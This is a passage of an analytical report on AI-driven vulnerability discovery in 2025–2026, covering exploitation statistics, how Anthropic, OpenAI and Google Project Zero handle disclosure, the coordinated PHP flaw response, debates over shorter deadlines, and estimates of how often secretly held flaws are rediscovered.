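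*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) covers the whole industry from January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly CVE disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, up from 127 in all of 2025. They had exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

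Zero-day attacks rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. Subtracting those from the totals leaves roughly 31 exploited N-days in 2025 and 53 in the first eight months of 2026, so the monthly rate of N-day exploitation rose to about two and a half times its 2025 level. Google's analysts suspect that attackers use AI to study patches and announcements because that takes less effort than finding new flaws, but the counts alone cannot confirm this. If they are right, the extra patches increase the risk for anyone who installs them late.

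The analysts also compared flaws that AI had probably found with the rest:

| | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Lets an attacker run code remotely | 50% | 26% |
| Rated low risk by Google | 39% | 69% |
| Rated medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Remainder | 3% | 3% |

AI-found flaws are more serious on average than other flaws because more of them are medium risk and fewer are low risk. The share above medium is about the same. Google's analysts attribute most of the difference to people often using AI tools on infrastructure and security boundaries. The comparison leaves out many AI-found flaws because CVE records have no standard label for them.

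The report's example of rapid exploitation is a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that Hacktron's AI agent found. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of publication, and five more groups were within seven days (Greig 2026, *Google*). The React flaw of 2025 drew attacks faster, within hours. A single case is not enough to establish the typical interval between publication and attack. Mosk could not estimate it either, because only five of the Glasswing companies' flaws from the launch period were first attacked after publication and within 90 days.

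VulnCheck's figures suggest that AI-found flaws have added little danger so far. In the first half of 2026 it identified 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. The Next Web notes that this was roughly the rate for all flaws, and CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* also reports no difference. VulnCheck knew of attacks on two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck's rates cannot be compared with Google's, because its catalogue of exploited flaws is much larger. In both datasets, however, most AI-found flaws have not been exploited, as far as anyone has detected.

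### Large vendors

A large vendor can pay people to write patches and choose its own release dates. In May Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks had put more than five times the usual number of patches into its latest release, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product had used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this pace to customers repairing their own code, without going through a volunteer in another organisation.

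Mozilla's work on Firefox showed that the effort was still considerable, but Cloudflare's team thought the model had a lower false-alarm rate than human testers.

These vendors can meet every 90-day deadline and still leave their customers further behind on updates, because the 90-day norm assumes that customers will install a patch once it is out. A hospital's IT department that used to assess a few dozen urgent fixes a month now receives hundreds, many bundled together. By 9 November, VulnCheck had counted 93,450 new CVEs in 2026, close to the 96,000 that Greig reported in September as the projection for the entire year.

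### Volunteer projects

Volunteer projects can struggle to handle the reports they receive. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. They were already dealing with a flood of low-quality AI-generated reports from other people, and good reports take longer to handle than bad ones because someone has to act on them.

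A disclosure deadline is a reasonable way to press a company that could fix a flaw but prefers not to. When someone who maintains a library in their spare time can't meet the deadline, publishing the flaw mostly harms the library's users, who have no patch to install. Waiting longer also puts those users at risk, because someone else could find the flaw.

If Anthropic had sent 75 reports a week instead of 150, the backlog of reports would have grown more slowly, but the pile of unsent findings would have grown faster and users would have been running the same unpatched code. Sending fewer reports at a time lets maintainers start with the worst flaws and spend less time sorting. This works only if the finder ranks the flaws correctly and keeps the unsent ones secure. Anthropic says it agrees on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it a large volume, and includes a patch or workaround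 where it can. An included patch saves the maintainer time writing one, but the maintainer still has to check it. The patch sent to curl, for example, was backwards.

### Products nobody maintains

By November, 1,452 of Anthropic's reports had no acknowledgement. Some had gone to abandoned projects, but the figure doesn't show how many, because other maintainers were busy or had only just received the report. Extending the deadline for an abandoned project is useless because no one is preparing a fix, and publishing the flaw when the deadline ends puts no one under pressure to fix it.

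Old network devices can stay exposed long after a flaw is published. The exploited flaws in Mosk's Chinese group were mostly in routers and cameras from makers such as Totolink and Tenda, devices that attackers assemble into networks of hijacked machines. The first public evidence of an attack came a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for the Glasswing companies. Some of those attacks may have begun earlier unnoticed, but if a flaw is still worth attacking after half a year, many owners have not patched it, either because they never installed an update or because the maker never offered one.

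Publication can still give the owners of an abandoned product a reason to unplug it, cut it off from the internet or replace the faulty component. But they first have to learn that their product is affected. A company that bought a camera system years ago may have no list of the open-source libraries inside, and neither Anthropic nor the author of the faulty library knows that the company uses it.

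## The rules AI developers set for themselves, 2025 to November 2026

Anthropic itself, rather than any law, set the 90-day limit that many of its reports overran. It gave late maintainers another 30 days and then chose a shorter limit for 2027. AI developers decide for themselves which code to search for flaws, whom to tell first, how long to stay quiet and what to publish. These choices affect how long users run vulnerable software and who knows about the flaws in the meantime. In that respect they resemble equities decisions, although the developers' published policies are meant to get flaws fixed.

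Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source code and closed products whose owners have authorised the research. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also covers flaws that OpenAI comes across while using other companies' products. Neither document gives criteria for choosing which projects to search first.

When OpenAI finds a flaw, a member of its disclosure team checks whether OpenAI uses the affected code and, if so, brings in the relevant internal teams. Any careful company would do this, but it lets OpenAI protect its own systems while the vendor's other customers are still exposed.

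Anthropic releases information about each flaw in steps, through the ledger on its dashboard. Before it tells the maintainer, it publishes only a hash of the finding and a date. After it sends the report, it adds the severity grades. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and the type of bug. Outsiders can therefore see that Anthropic has committed to thousands of findings without learning where the flaws are.

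### The written policies side by side

Google's clearest rules are those of Project Zero, which follows the company's general disclosure policy but sometimes tries variations on it. The table uses Anthropic's terms for reports sent from 1 January 2027 and Project Zero's terms from November 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human check before a report | Generally, by a security researcher | By a security engineer | Researchers send a detailed technical description |
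| Default deadline | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | None | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days | No set period, but OpenAI may publish | 7 days |
| Maintainer does not reply | Outside coordinator after 15 days, publication at the deadline | OpenAI may publish or tell others | Publication at the deadline |
| Extension | 14 days on request if a fix is progressing, or 7 if attackers are using the flaw | No deadline to extend | Rare exceptions |
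| Telling third parties early | Coordinators, and affected parties when one pattern runs through many projects | Government and other response bodies, in the US and abroad, without the vendor's consent if necessary | Not by default |
| Promise not to use or sell findings | None | None | The default against sharing would also restrict sales |

Maintainers' preferences have partly determined how much human checking a report gets. When Anthropic found its first Firefox flaw with Opus 4.6, one researcher reproduced it and two more confirmed it before the company filed a report. By then the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Few volunteer projects could sort through that many unchecked crashes, but Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each one.

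Anthropic's policy commits it to "generally" having a human review reports before it sends them. It sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports on its November dashboard without an outside firm's check, though its own staff may have looked at some of those. Human review will matter more in 2027, because the new deadlines exclude AI findings that no human has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that Anthropic did not say which deadline those findings follow. A maintainer who receives one may not know how long there is to fix it.

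OpenAI requires an engineer to review each flaw that an automated system finds, and a second engineer to review each flaw that an engineer finds. It also runs Patch the Planet, a programme that helps open-source projects with security and starts each engagement by consulting the maintainer. According to OpenAI, the security firm Trail of Bits committed its whole research organisation to the programme's first phase, to check flaws and to write and test patches with maintainers. These researchers address the shortage of people that held up Anthropic's reports, but only for projects in the programme.

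Anthropic's deadline now varies with a flaw's severity, which makes grading more contentious. The company generally defers to the maintainer's grade, so a maintainer who rates a flaw moderate instead of high gains 15 days. Maintainers usually know best how people use their code, but one who is short of time now has a reason to choose the lower grade. Honest graders can also differ widely, as they did over the OpenSSL flaw that its maintainers rated low and the US database listed as critical. If attackers are already using the flaw, the seven-day limit applies whatever the grade.

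OpenAI set no deadlines because it expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix properly (*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025). It can still publish a flaw if it judges that the vendor is unreachable, has not acted with "appropriate diligence" or seems unlikely to act. A vendor that makes slow but steady progress has no date to meet. OpenAI's policy also sets no date for reconsidering a flaw that it has reported and nobody has fixed, whereas the VEP charter requires the US government to reconsider each retained flaw every year.

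OpenAI reserves the right to inform national computer emergency teams, CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) and similar bodies abroad "in addition to, or instead of" the vendor. Read literally, this lets OpenAI tell a government about a flaw without ever telling the company that could fix it. The likely purpose is to reach users when a vendor has disappeared or refuses to help, but the policy does not limit what the recipients may do with the information.

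Anthropic's policy does not mention governments, but its escalation rule could still involve them. If a maintainer does not respond, the case goes to an outside coordinator. One such coordinator, CERT/CC, may tell its sponsors about a flaw before publication. Anthropic now aims to escalate after 15 days instead of 30, so more cases could reach outside coordinators.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to refrain from selling its findings or using them against anyone. This is not evidence that either has done so, and both say their policies are meant to get flaws fixed. A promise made on the same terms as those policies would not bind them very firmly. OpenAI reserves the right to depart from its policy and states that the document creates no contract or rights. Anthropic describes its deadlines as aims and makes an exception for any "compelling security-related reason", which it does not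 define.

### The PHP flaws and OpenAI's five-stage plan

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP, an open-source programming language. In August 2026 the security firm Calif, working through Patch the Planet, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to find a critical flaw in it. Wiz, another security firm, independently found that flaw and a second one, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a website's server.

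PHP's maintainers led the repairs, while OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others supplied research and prepared defences. The group kept the flaws secret for about two months, intending to release the patches and the news together. On 21 October, Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reported that the process had been a model of cooperation until it "broke down" at the end. Companies scrambled to patch, and many websites went offline beforehand as a precaution. Amazon's cloud division had seen attempts to exploit the flaws before they became public, though it was unsure whether any had succeeded on real systems. The attackers may have learned of the flaws through a leak, which would suggest that the group had told too many people, or they may have found the flaws themselves, in which case the two months of secrecy gave them longer to use them.

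OpenAI published a plan for such cases the same day. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, assess its impact, and build and test a fix. They also use frontier models to look for ways around the patch and for related flaws.
2. Organisations that protect many others get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix for an older release, while a security company writes filters to block the attack.
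3. The responders bring in governments. For PHP, these included CISA, two White House bodies (the Super Intelligence Force and the Office of the National Cyber Director) and international partners.
4. Once they have settled the fix and the publication plan, maintainers tell more distributors, hosting providers and operators.
5. After the patch ships, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

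The second and fourth stages address the problem that Copy Fail exposed, when distributors learned of a flaw too late to have patches ready. They also create more places where information about a flaw could leak. OpenAI would choose early recipients by their protective role, the time they need and their ability to keep a secret, and would give each only what its job requires. One recipient might get a list of warning signs to look for in network logs, and another a working exploit. OpenAI acknowledges that a capable attacker can use even a vague warning to work out which component to search.

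The plan gives maintainers the final say on who is told early. That fits poorly with OpenAI's 2025 policy, which lets the company inform government bodies without the maintainer's consent. A volunteer maintainer might also find it hard to refuse a government or large hosting company that wants to be told. Zorz reports no restriction on how governments may use what they learn in the third stage. The VEP charter exempts flaws found by researchers if they are meant to be disclosed rapidly. That exemption would probably cover the PHP flaws in the United States, but the charter does not bind the international partners.

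OpenAI asked for advice on how long secrecy should last, how to balance early warning against leaks, and how to repair old software versions that no longer get updates. It also asked whether governments or operators should exploit a flaw in order to patch machines that they own or manage but can no longer log in to. In the long run, OpenAI envisages continuous scanning of the whole internet, with a system that alerts website owners or installs the patch itself. Such a system would help with abandoned devices, where disclosure deadlines have no effect, but it would need standing permission to break into other people's computers and a supply of working exploits that someone would have to guard.

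### Tying each disclosure to evidence and a person

After the PHP release, *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) proposed a more formal way to control who may release what (PHP2Shell is a nickname for the two flaws). Syed and Khan worry that people can keep relying on an approval after the evidence behind it has changed. For example, a reviewer might approve a private report to a vendor, and someone might later treat that approval as permission to publish, even though the list of affected versions has changed.

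Under their scheme, a human approval applies only to one version of the evidence, one text, one audience and one period. If any of these changes, the approval lapses and a person has to give a new one. An AI system may summarise evidence, suggest recipients or draft a fix, but it cannot sign as a human or change an embargo. The requirements rise with the risk:

| Action | Evidence needed | Who approves |
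|---|---|---|
| Private report to the vendor | Credible observations, with uncertainty labelled | A responsible human reviewer |
| Telling another organisation | Reason to think it is exposed, and a verified contact | The vendor's or coordinator's delegate |
| Public advisory | A reviewed text matching the current evidence, with control tests or a recorded exception | Designated human signers |
| Emergency notice | A credible urgent signal, with details limited to what defenders need | The human on call |

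In the strictest evidence test, an organisation other than the finder runs the same attack on the vulnerable version of a program, on a harmless control and, if a fix exists, on the fixed version. The result counts only if the attack works on the vulnerable version and fails on the others. This would catch cases where a model reported an ordinary crash as a way to take control. Running two AI agents inside one company does not count as independent confirmation.

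The PHP case shows why the evidence has to describe an exact setup. A website can run PHP inside its web server or as a separate service, and a test of one setup does not prove that the other is vulnerable. Even after an administrator installs the patched package, an old PHP process can keep running the flawed code.

Syed and Khan tested a program that enforces their rules on 675 invented cases. It accepted all 25 valid cases and rejected all 650 that broke a rule. When they removed safeguards one at a time, the program accepted between 25 and 75 invalid cases each time. The test shows that the program follows their rules, but they acknowledge it does not show that the rules lead to faster disclosure or fewer attacks. PHP's maintainers did not use the scheme, and Syed and Khan do not claim that it would have prevented the early attacks.

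The scheme's main drawback is that it would add work for reviewers, who are already the scarcest people in the process. At the start of November, outside firms had yet to check more than 31,000 of Anthropic's candidates, and the backlog would grow faster if two organisations had to reproduce each one. The scheme eases this by letting a private report go out on incomplete evidence. The fuller checks might be worth the extra work for flaws like those in PHP, where a mistake affects millions of websites, but they make little sense for a low-severity bug in curl.

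### Shorter deadlines and the case against them

On 13 November, three days before Anthropic's announcement, Project Zero replaced its 90+30 rule. Its deadline stays at 90 days for now, falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and reaches 30 on 3 January 2028. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) gives several reasons for shortening the deadline. One is that AI has made it more likely that someone else, possibly a criminal, will find the same flaw, so each day of secrecy now carries more risk.

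Silvanovich also argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that vendors should assume no delay, a model she calls "reasonable, though imperfect". On that assumption, withholding the details for another 30 days, as the old rule did, gives users a false sense of safety. Anthropic, by contrast, will still wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, down from 45.

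The evidence favours Silvanovich when the patch is public source code, since Kaufman's small test suggested that a model can recognise a security fix from the code alone. Defenders could also use the withheld details to write filters or look for past break-ins. But recognising a fix is easier than building a reliable exploit, so the extra month may hold back less capable attackers.

The volume of flaws also matters, because Project Zero now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year. Under the old rule, its staff had to agree with each vendor on whether a bug was fixed and whether a grace period applied, and Silvanovich writes that this is becoming unmanageable. Some vendors that comply today will miss the new limits. One that takes 47 days to ship a patch is well within the present deadline, but from January 2028 it would be 17 days late.

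Project Zero gives vendors more than a year to adapt to its 30-day limit, while Anthropic cuts its deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30 in one step, about six weeks after announcing the change. Anthropic argues that the old norm assumed repairs at human speed and little rediscovery, and that models can now help write the fixes. It reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate. Even when a model drafts a patch quickly, a maintainer still has to review it, test it and make sure it does not break other people's software.

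Red Hat, which sells and supports a version of Linux, defends a slower process. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) argues that however fast AI finds flaws and creates exploits, disclosure still needs a process driven by people and trust. A company like Red Hat takes fixes from hundreds of open-source projects and adapts them for the older versions its customers run. Willis calls the delay between the original fix and the product maker's release the "upstream patch gap". A deadline for the original project does not close that gap, and may widen it if the project publishes before the distributors are ready.

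Hurried patches can also do damage. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA within a week. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites reporting that the rush to patch was breaking things. The timing suggests a link but does not establish what caused each outage. The paper also reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. A regional hospital cannot do that, so a faster schedule may lead it to install updates with less testing or fall further behind.

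Others reply that secrecy is already failing, regardless of the pace that would suit those making repairs. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which weakens embargoes in open-source projects. Those projects do much of their work publicly, so a code change or new test can reveal the flaw before any announcement. Madhavapeddy therefore wants faster patches and releases. The PHP attacks, which began before publication, are consistent with this concern, although nobody has shown that the attackers used AI.

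PHP also shows how hard a 30-day deadline would be to meet. The repair took about two months, even with help from OpenAI, Wiz and Cloudflare. Under Anthropic's 2027 deadline, the flaws would have become public without a patch around day 44, after the 14-day extension, unless Anthropic had used its exception for unusually complex repairs.

For most volunteer projects, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 may do little except publish flaws two months earlier. In the previous section's queue model, a report sent on 2 November has a 98% chance of being unpatched on day 30 and a 95% chance on day 90. The model overstates the problem for serious flaws, which maintainers fix first, and it does not allow for maintainers working faster under pressure. A large vendor might well speed up, because it can move staff to repairs, but a volunteer who already works every free evening probably can't. The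 users of that volunteer's project benefit from earlier publication only if it warns them of a flaw that attackers would otherwise have found between day 30 and day 90.

### When the flaw is in the mathematics

All these deadlines depend on somebody being able to ship a fix. Somebody often can, even in cryptography. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptographic library on billions of devices, and built an exploit that could forge the certificate of a bank's website. The error was in wolfSSL's code, so its maintainers could patch it, and Anthropic held back the full analysis until they had. But when the weakness is in the cryptographic scheme itself, every correct implementation has it and no single vendor can remove it.

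Suppose a model finds an attack that halves the key strength of a candidate for a digital-signature standard. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so a drop from 128 bits to 64 makes the scheme about 18 billion billion times easier to break.

If nobody has deployed the signature scheme, publishing the attack puts no users at risk and stops anyone from adopting the scheme. A long embargo would protect nobody and might leave other cryptographers refining a broken scheme. If the same attack emerged five years after adoption, publishing it immediately would expose every system that relied on the scheme's signatures before a replacement was installed.

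An attack on old RSA keys would raise the same difficulty. RSA is a long-established scheme for encryption and signatures, and experts have for years advised people to replace its old, short 1024-bit keys. A model might find a way to factor these keys (recover the secret numbers behind them) with less computation than known methods need.

There is no single vendor to whom a finder can report a weakness of this kind. Software makers can make their products reject short keys, but each owner has to replace the keys already in use, and some of those keys are in devices that nobody can update. A finder can't tell all the software makers and owners privately. When a flaw requires a change to a technical specification, Anthropic agrees a timetable with the vendor, and CERT/CC has long extended its deadline for such flaws. Neither rule specifies who should negotiate for a scheme that thousands of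 companies use and none controls. A standards body could set a date for dropping short keys, but it could not make every owner comply.

A weakness in an old cryptographic scheme, unlike a patched bug, can stay useful to a spy for as long as old equipment stays in service. An agency that has recorded encrypted traffic may also be able to read it later if it recovers the key, even if new keys have since been issued. An intelligence agency would therefore especially want to keep such a finding secret, and the developer has no patch date by which to judge when publication is safe.

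The developer could announce that the keys are unsafe but withhold the method. Owners would have time to replace the keys, but they would be paying for replacements on the developer's word. Outside cryptographers could check the method privately and confirm that it works. Even then, other researchers would know that an attack exists and roughly where to look, and with capable models they might find it within weeks.

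## Whether a secret flaw stays secret: rediscovery from 2017 to 2026

An agency that keeps a flaw secret, like a developer who holds back an attack on an encryption scheme, runs the risk that somebody else will find it. Security researchers call this rediscovery, or a collision. Keeping the flaw secret harms ordinary users only if someone else finds or steals it. If a criminal finds it, users face attacks that an early report could have prevented.

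### The bet behind a kept flaw

Consider one flaw over the coming year. An agency that gave the public's safety the same weight as its own work would keep the flaw only if

V > (r × a + s) × H

- V is the value of the intelligence it expects from the flaw that year, beyond what it could get by other means.
- r is the chance that someone outside the agency finds the flaw that year.
- a is the chance that such a finder attacks with it instead of reporting it.
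- s is the chance that someone steals the flaw from the agency and uses it.
- H is the harm those attacks would do, beyond the harm that would follow from reporting the flaw now. (Reporting causes some harm too, through attacks on machines that lack the patch.)

Nobody can confidently put V and H in the same units, but the inequality shows how much the decision depends on r. Suppose half of all finders would attack and the yearly chance of theft is 1%. If r is 5.7%, the bracketed term is about 3.9%, so the agency should keep the flaw unless the harm would be more than 26 times the intelligence value. If r is 50%, the term is 26%, and the agency should disclose the flaw once the harm is about four times the intelligence value.

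Rediscovery also reduces V, because a second finder who reports the flaw gets it patched and ends the agency's access. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argued that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, a US review board acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose anything from the NSA's stock. In 2017 two research teams published estimates of how often flaws are rediscovered.

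### Two estimates from 2017

Ablon and Bogart (2017), researchers at the US think tank RAND, got access to the records of a private group that found flaws and built exploits for them. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, they call the group BUSBY to protect its identity. BUSBY had supplied exploits to nation-state actors, and many of its members had worked for such actors, according to Dark Reading's *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows*. The flaws it found are therefore probably more like those an intelligence agency keeps than those in a public database are.

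The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. For 127 of them, Ablon and Bogart knew when BUSBY had found the flaw and whether outsiders had since made it public. Many of these flaws were still secret when the study ended, so averaging only the completed lifetimes would have given too low a figure. Ablon and Bogart instead used survival analysis, a method from medical research that accounts for patients still alive at the end of a trial. They estimated that a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8). A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months and half within about five years, while a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

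Ablon and Bogart calculated the collision rate by imagining an owner who checks the stock at regular intervals and discards any flaws that have become public. The median share of the stock that outsiders had disclosed since the previous check was 5.76% with yearly checks and 0.87% with checks every 90 days. Over the whole 14 years, outsiders disclosed about 40%.

The 5.7% figure may be too low even for BUSBY's own flaws. If flaws become public at a constant rate, as Ablon and Bogart assumed, an average life of 6.9 years implies that about 13.5% become public each year (1 − e^(−1/6.9)). Much of the gap is probably because the two calculations cover different sets of exploits and a median is little affected by years when unusually many flaws became public. Both calculations also count a flaw as found only once it is public. If a foreign spy agency had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept it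 secret, the study would have recorded the flaw as still undiscovered by others.

An equities board would like to know which flaws are safe to keep. Ablon and Bogart found no feature, such as the type of flaw, the platform or access to the source code, that reliably predicted a long life, but their sample may have been too small to detect a real difference.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used the bug records of four open-source products to count the flaws that at least two separate parties had reported. They included only flaws rated high or critical, except in OpenSSL, where they also included medium ones.

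| Product | Period | Flaws | Found more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

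These are the revised figures from October 2017. In July, Herr and colleagues had published rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox. They had also suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the US government had kept secret and others had rediscovered. When they checked the Chrome records by hand, they found that many supposed duplicates came from Google's own automated testing or from one person reporting twice. They corrected the rates and removed the estimate about flaws kept by the government, acknowledging that no public research showed how those flaws differ from other flaws.

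The revised rates have errors in both directions. They miss some rediscoveries because the count for each flaw stops when a patch comes out, since people then have little reason to report it again. Some projects also do not record second finders. Two groups found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. The rates also include some second finds that were not independent, because researchers follow each other's work.

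The two teams got different answers mainly because they measured different things. Ablon and Bogart started with flaws that one skilled group, BUSBY, had turned into exploits, and measured how often other people found the same flaws. Herr and colleagues started with flaws already reported in popular products that many bounty hunters were searching at once. If one bounty hunter can find a flaw, another probably can too. BUSBY may also have used different methods, since reading code by hand often finds different flaws from fuzzing. About 60% of BUSBY's exploits were for closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's.

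BUSBY's record is the better guide to an agency's stock, but it is thin evidence because, as Herr and colleagues point out, the sample is small and outsiders cannot check it. They also mention a rough test on the NSA's own tools. Of five serious flaws in a Shadow Brokers leak, one had already turned up in attacks and been patched, which would be a rate of 20%. They advise scepticism about this figure because nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock had leaked.

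### From one flaw to a stockpile

If the chance that someone else will find a given flaw within a year is 5.7%, the chance that someone will find at least one in a stock of 50 is about 95% (1 − 0.943^50). A stock of that size fits Healey's estimate that the US government held dozens in 2016. The table repeats the calculation with the other rates from 2017, treating each as a yearly risk.

| Yearly risk for each flaw | Basis | At least one of 10 found | At least one of 50 found | Expected finds among 50 |
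|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart, median year | 44% | 95% | 3 |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all products | 74% | 99.9% | 6 |
| 13.5% | Implied by Ablon and Bogart's average life | 77% | 99.9% | 7 |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 92% | Over 99.9% | 11 |

For a sizeable stock of flaws, the last column matters most, because at least one loss is close to certain. Each flaw can pass the inequality on its own even if outsiders find several of them a year. British inspectors had this aggregate risk in mind when they questioned how GCHQ assessed its holdings.

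The calculation assumes that the flaws are independent, so that finding one does not make finding another more likely. That assumption fails when many people search the same code with similar AI models. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody finds anything, but in the tenth a new model reaches the public and has a 57% chance of exposing each flaw. The average risk for each flaw is still 5.7% a year. The chance of losing at least one of the 50 in a given year falls from 95% to 10%, but in the bad year the agency loses about 28 of them together. Vendors would have to patch all 28 at once while attackers searched for the same flaws. After several quiet years, an agency could easily conclude that its stock was safe.

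Widely available models also raise the average risk of rediscovery. Anthropic found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw in a series of a thousand Mythos runs. If one run in a thousand finds that flaw, a rival who tries once will almost certainly miss it, but if a thousand people each try once, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds it (1 − 0.999^1000). An agency that finds a flaw with a commercial model knows that the model can find it. It could not assume that about a flaw that its best analyst took months to discover.

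### Duplicate reports and copied discoveries in 2026

The 2026 evidence on AI rediscovery comes mostly from maintainers describing the reports they receive. Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an email discussion among open-source security specialists, that different groups were reporting the same Linux kernel flaws within the few days it took to merge a fix. Clemens Lang of Red Hat had seen independent groups using language models report the same flaw during its embargo. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* recounts that in May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" on the kernel's security list from people using the same tools. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg describes curl receiving very detailed duplicate reports.

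The closest figure to a rediscovery rate comes from Douglas Bagnall (2026), a developer of Samba, an open-source file-sharing program. In the same email discussion, he estimated that "maybe a third" of the project's valid security bugs are reported by more than one person. That is well above the 12.7% of 2017, but it is his impression of one project, and he gives no earlier figure for comparison.

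Maintainers also see only part of the problem. Jacob Bachmeyer (2026), another participant, pointed out that if the second finder is honest, the maintainer gets a duplicate report, and if not, attacks begin while everyone else is still observing the embargo. Some in the discussion concluded that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public. Bagnall replied that the same models help attackers build exploits from patches, so patching at the same time matters more than before.

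Anthropic could publish a better measure of rediscovery, because it learns when one of its findings matches a flaw someone else has reported. But it marks these findings "withdrawn" in its ledger, a label that also covers retracted and edited findings, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate from it. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity of VulnCheck found several flaws that maintainers appeared to have patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to clear its backlog at its early pace, and expected other people using AI to find many of the same flaws in the meantime.

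Different models can also find the same flaw. Niels Provos wrote the OpenBSD code that contained the 27-year-old error. In *The Day After the Zero-Days*, Provos (2026) reports reproducing Mythos's discovery with two of Anthropic's generally available models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and with GLM 5.1, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). His program took each model through fixed stages of analysis and testing, and each audit cost tens to low hundreds of dollars. This was not a blind test, because the flaw was already public and Provos knew the code better than anyone. Still, the result suggests that restricting Mythos protected that flaw for weeks or months at most.

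Open-weight models have kept improving since then. PentesterLab (2026) describes an August test in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed flaws. Aikido judged that the open-weight GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek now ranked among the frontier models. Most models found substantially more when Aikido combined their three runs, because a second attempt often took a different path through the code. Two people using the same model will therefore not always find the same flaw, but someone who can afford many runs will find much of what others have found. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot cut off someone who uses it for attacks.

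In May 2026 Google's threat analysts concluded with high confidence that attackers had used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day that bypassed two-factor login. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, calls it the first documented case of attackers doing this. It shows that criminals or spies can find zero-days with AI, but not that anyone else had been keeping this one secret.

Shared training data may make collisions more likely. Resilient Cyber also reports Rival Security's analysis of a flaw that Mythos found in FreeBSD, another open-source operating system. The faulty function matched one that developers had patched elsewhere in 2007, and the older code was in the model's training data.

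The curl project's experience suggests less overlap between finders, since Mythos appears to have missed dozens of flaws there that others later found. Even in heavily searched code, one good system can miss what another finds. Duplicate reports are also a biased sample, because the easiest flaws attract the most finders. The 2026 evidence still makes a yearly rediscovery rate of 5.7% hard to defend for flaws in popular open-source code. It is much weaker evidence about a flaw in closed software that took an expert team months to find.

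### Has keeping flaws lost most of its value?

A flaw kept secret is worth less if it will not last. If the yearly risk of loss rose to 50%, the average life would drop from 6.9 years to about 17 months. Getting into a hard target such as a modern phone often takes several flaws used in sequence, and the sequence fails if any one of them is lost. Four flaws that each carry a 5.7% yearly risk of loss have a 79% chance of all surviving the year. At 20% each, the chance is 41%.

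But 17 months may be long enough for some buyers. One exploit team told Ablon and Bogart that its customers were happy if an exploit stayed secret for a year, and that it preferred its flaws to disappear after 18 months so it could sell new ones. If a flaw will probably be gone in two years, an agency planning a single operation next month loses little, but one that wants to watch a foreign ministry for a decade loses much more.

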